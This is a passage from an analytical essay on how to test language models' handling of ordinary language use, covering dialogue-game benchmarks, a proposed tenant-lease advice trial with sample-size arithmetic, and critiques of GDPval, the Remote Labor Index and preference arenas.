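| Game | What the players do | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it | Knowledge of the language and the world |
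| Wordle | Guess a five-letter word from feedback on each letter | The same, plus learning from feedback |
| Drawing | One describes a grid of symbols, and the other reproduces it | Keeping track of a situation |
| Reference | One describes one of three grids, and the other picks it out | Connecting words with what they refer to |
| Private and shared | Answer a travel agent's questions, and say between answers what the agent already knows | Keeping track of another person's knowledge |

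A program relays the messages and stops any game in which a player keeps breaking the rules. The overall score is the share of games finished multiplied by the quality of play. In the drawing game, for example, GPT-4 finished 77.5% of its games with an average quality of 89, while GPT-3.5 finished 97.5% with an average of 60. GPT-4 had the highest overall score in 2023, 59.5 out of 100.

Models have improved greatly since. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, report an average quality of 86.9 for human players on the original games and 82.2 for o3-mini, then the best model. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, had nine models play 14 games in 30 languages. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 overall, Claude Opus 4.8 84.4, and the best model with downloadable weights 68.2. The games had changed, so these scores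 do not show that GPT-5.4 had overtaken people, but they leave little room to distinguish between stronger models in English. The gap was much wider in Irish, where GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 and the best downloadable model 40.5.

Schlangen repeats a warning from the philosopher John Haugeland about this kind of test. Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU appeared to understand instructions about toy blocks, but Haugeland objected that its world had lost everything that could require real understanding, and resembled a playroom only "as a paper plane approximates a duck". Schlangen's answer is to make games more complex in stages, for example by moving from typing to speech or from fixed surroundings to changing ones. That would help with some of what a toy world leaves out, but it would not give the players a reason to care about the result the way a tenant cares about keeping her home.

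Most of these games are artificial tasks by de Vries and colleagues' standard, and the 2026 version of clembench even includes GuessWhat. This objection is decisive against using the scores as evidence that a program is useful, but it matters less for a narrow claim, such as that a model can keep track of what its partner knows.

Another weakness is that the models usually play with copies of themselves. In the 2023 reference game, two copies of GPT-4 succeeded 75% of the time, but mixed pairs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 succeeded only 47.5% or 57.5% of the time, depending on which model gave the description. GPT-3.5 was weaker, which may explain the whole difference, but a model may also be unusually good at following its own descriptions. Testing how well a model communicates with people would require games with human partners.

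A test can also let a model ask questions without measuring whether it uses them well. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave two players different information and a fixed total length for their messages, which they could spread over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should never hurt, since the players could send the same messages in smaller pieces. But most models did no better with more turns, and they did worse in games about identifying a picture, largely because they guessed too early. In one of these games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when 16 were allowed.

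Pairs of people playing a similar picture game used only about 60 words per picture and succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than the models. The people spoke aloud, had no length limit and chose among more pictures, so the comparison is rough. The main models in the experiment are also old now, though some newer Gemini models followed the same pattern.

### Six requirements and their costs

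These proposals, together with the failures of earlier benchmarks, suggest six requirements for testing how well a system handles some ordinary use of language.

An ecologically valid test needs a task that an identifiable group of people want done. "Understanding documents" is too vague, because a tenant and a historian may read the same lease for different purposes.

Researchers also need what Brunswik called representative design, which means sampling the situations people face as well as the people. A thousand tenants in one block of flats may all have the same lease, so testing all of them could still cover only one document.

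The system should have the context a human helper would have, and no more. RTE items usually supply too little, because they are only a sentence or two taken from a document. When the Oxford researchers tested medical models directly, they gave the models more than a helper would get, including symptoms that people often leave out.

Both sides must be able to repair misunderstandings, as people do in conversation. Testing this properly requires a live partner instead of a recorded conversation. De Vries and colleagues describe a common method in which a model receives a recorded conversation and writes only the next reply. If the model would have made a mistake at the second turn, the recording has the human operator's correct reply there instead, so nobody finds out whether the model could have recovered.

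The test should measure success by whether the person got what they needed. Their satisfaction is worth recording, but someone independent must also check the result, because the person who asked often cannot tell whether the answer was right.

Finally, the comparison group has to fit the claim. To show that a system helps tenants, researchers should compare tenants who use it with tenants who do not. To show that it is as good as a professional adviser, they should compare it with advisers who have the same information.

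Each requirement has a price.

| Requirement | Money | Privacy | Control | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task people want done | Finding people with the need | Taking part reveals that need | People choose what to ask | Needs change over time |
| Sampled situations | Many different documents | Strangers' documents | Rare cases may not appear | Each new sample gives a slightly different score |
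| Ordinary context | Preparing long documents | Names, addresses and rents | Errors have more possible causes | Good, if researchers can store the documents |
| Repair | A person's time for every conversation | People reveal more as they talk | Each conversation takes its own course | No two runs are the same |
| A useful result | Expert judges | Following up what people did | Luck and other advice affect results | Judges disagree, and rules change |
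| A suitable comparison | Recruiting more groups | Records of more people | Groups may differ by chance | Each comparison needs new people |

Meeting all six requirements in full is too expensive for most tests. A designer who wants to test a thousand versions of a model has good reason to use a game that costs little to repeat. A full run of clembench, for example, cost about $50 in 2023.

### A test built around tenants' questions

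Suppose a city's housing advice service is considering a language model for one kind of query: whether a lease permits something that the tenant wants to do. Its test could run as follows:

1. The service invites everyone who arrives with such a question and selects participants at random from those who agree. Staff remove names and addresses from the leases.
2. In a pilot, tenants type their questions to a hidden human adviser. The researchers use the conversations to learn what people ask and what they forget to mention. These tenants take no part in the main test.
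3. The researchers randomly assign 1,200 other tenants to three equal groups. One group uses the model, another chats with a human adviser, and the third uses the lease and whatever else its members would normally consult.
4. Each tenant then records a conclusion: the lease permits the plan, forbids it, permits it on a stated condition, or does not settle the matter.
5. A lawyer who does not know the tenant's group reads the lease, asks about the facts and reaches a verdict. Another lawyer does the same from the lease and the notes, and a third settles disagreements.
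6. The lawyers correct any mistaken conclusion before the tenant acts on it. The score is the share of tenants in each group whose original conclusion was right.

Suppose one tenant writes, "Can Biscuit stay with me for a couple of weeks?" Biscuit is her sister's dog. Her lease forbids animals overnight without the landlord's written consent, but a definition twenty pages later counts text messages as writing. The landlord has already texted her that the dog is welcome. The lease therefore permits the visit, but the model can know this only by asking who Biscuit is and whether the landlord has agreed.

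An RTE item and a SQuAD item based on the same lease would be much simpler.

| | RTE item | SQuAD item | Lease test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The clause about animals | The paragraph containing the clause | The whole lease |
| Question | Does it follow that a dog may stay overnight without consent? | Whose written consent does a tenant need? | Can Biscuit stay for a couple of weeks? |
| Who wrote it | An annotator | A crowdworker looking at the paragraph | A tenant who wants to know |
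| Facts missing from the text | None | None | What Biscuit is, and what the landlord said |
| Right answer | No | "The landlord" | Yes, because the landlord agreed by text |
| What counts as success | The right label | The right words | The tenant reaches the right conclusion |

A system could get both of the simpler items right and still wrongly tell the tenant to turn the dog away.

If 80% of the 400 tenants who use the model reach the right conclusion, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 3.9 percentage points. If 90% of the 400 who chat with an adviser reach it, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 4.9 points. The test would then be large enough to show that the advisers did better.

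These margins assume that the tenants' results are independent. Suppose instead that each group's leases come from 40 letting agents, with ten tenants per agent, and that results for tenants of the same agent have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so 400 tenants give as much information as about 210 independent ones. The margin for the model's group rises from 3.9 to 5.4 points. Recruiting extra tenants from new agents would reduce the margin more than recruiting the same number from the existing agents.

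The lawyers are likely to be the main expense. If their verdicts take an hour per tenant at $100 an hour, they will cost $120,000 in total. A test with 100 tenants per group would cost a quarter as much but double the margins of error. Testing a new model would also require new tenants, because the original ones would already have answers to their questions.

Besides the trial with tenants, which tests whether the model's advice helps, the service could add a cheaper, more artificial test of the model's reading that it can repeat. Researchers could take a saved conversation, delete the lease's definition that counts text messages as writing, and have the model write its final answer again. If the new answer still relies on the landlord's text message without questioning whether it counts as writing, the model may be relying on what leases usually contain rather than on this one.

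Even a very good result would apply only to the leases and tenants that the service sampled. Tenants who seek advice may also differ from those who don't. Some errors would have little to do with language, because local law can override what a lease permits, and the lawyers should record those cases separately.

### Tests based on professional work

The best-known attempts to make benchmarks realistic come from paid work and from people's preferences between answers. They meet different requirements.

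| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Preference arenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose task? | Professionals' | Freelancers' | The visitor's own |
| Situations | Occupations chosen by economic weight, tasks supplied by experts | Real freelance projects | Whatever visitors bring |
| Context | Detailed instructions and files | Detailed instructions | Whatever the visitor provides |
| Repair | None | Little need for it | The visitor can reply |
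| Success | An expert judges the work as good as a professional's or better | Judges find the work at least as good as a professional's | The visitor prefers the answer |
| People compared | Experienced professionals | Professionals | None |

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from experts in 44 occupations for OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval*. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. Work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, was rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

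GDPval is strong on sampling because Patwardhan and colleagues started with the largest sectors of the US economy and chose mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. But they excluded tasks that require communication between people, which removes much of the language people use at work. The models also received unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, which a professional would probably have asked about.

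The experts' reasons for their choices show that GDPval measures more than language understanding. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Telling it to check its documents removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points, presumably without improving its understanding of the requests. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. That is closer to a failure of understanding, though a model can understand an instruction and still be unable to carry it out.

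OpenAI did not include GDPval in its results for GPT-6 Astra, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. It rates models with Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with a score of 1866. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human experts' work scores about 1000 in version 2. If version 2.1 uses the same scale, Claude's work would have about a 99% chance of beating a professional's under the standard Elo formula (1 / (1 + 10^(−866/400))).

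That figure needs caution because Gemini 3 Pro, instead of human experts, judged the work in an earlier version, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains. An automated judge may consistently prefer work that professionals would not. The rating is good evidence of progress since 2025, but it does not show that 99 out of 100 professionals would choose Claude's work.

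A lower rating also doesn't necessarily mean worse understanding. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on version 2 of the test, although it gained 6 points on the firm's general index. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less checking and polishing.

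The freelance projects in Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) involve even more skills besides language. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them to a professional's standard. A model that produces a good animation from a written brief has probably understood the brief well enough, but one that produces a bad animation may have understood every word and lacked the skill to draw it. Researchers could distinguish misunderstanding from lack of skill by having the model first explain what the client wants and asking the client whether the explanation is right.

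### What visitors to an arena prefer

In a preference arena, a visitor sends the same request to two unnamed models and chooses the better answer. Schlangen and colleagues consider this more ecologically valid than a test with fixed answers, because people bring their own aims and can continue the conversation. However, researchers cannot control what the test covers or repeat it exactly.

The best-known platform, Arena, has collected comparisons from millions of users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. In July 2026 its ranking broadly matched Artificial Analysis' results for six kinds of professional work, and Claude Fable 5 came first in all six. This agreement is weaker support for either ranking than it seems, because stronger models tend to do better on almost any test.

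Arena's visitors are also self-selected, and some may want to test the models more than they want an answer. Those who want an answer must usually choose a reply before they can find out whether it was right. The tenant might see one reply saying that Biscuit can stay and another asking whether Biscuit is an animal. She may well prefer the definite answer, even if it was only a guess that the landlord had agreed.

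An arena could partly correct for this by asking voters a week later whether they had used the answer and how things had turned out. Many would not reply, and some would still not know, but the other responses would at least show how often the preferred answer had been the useful one.
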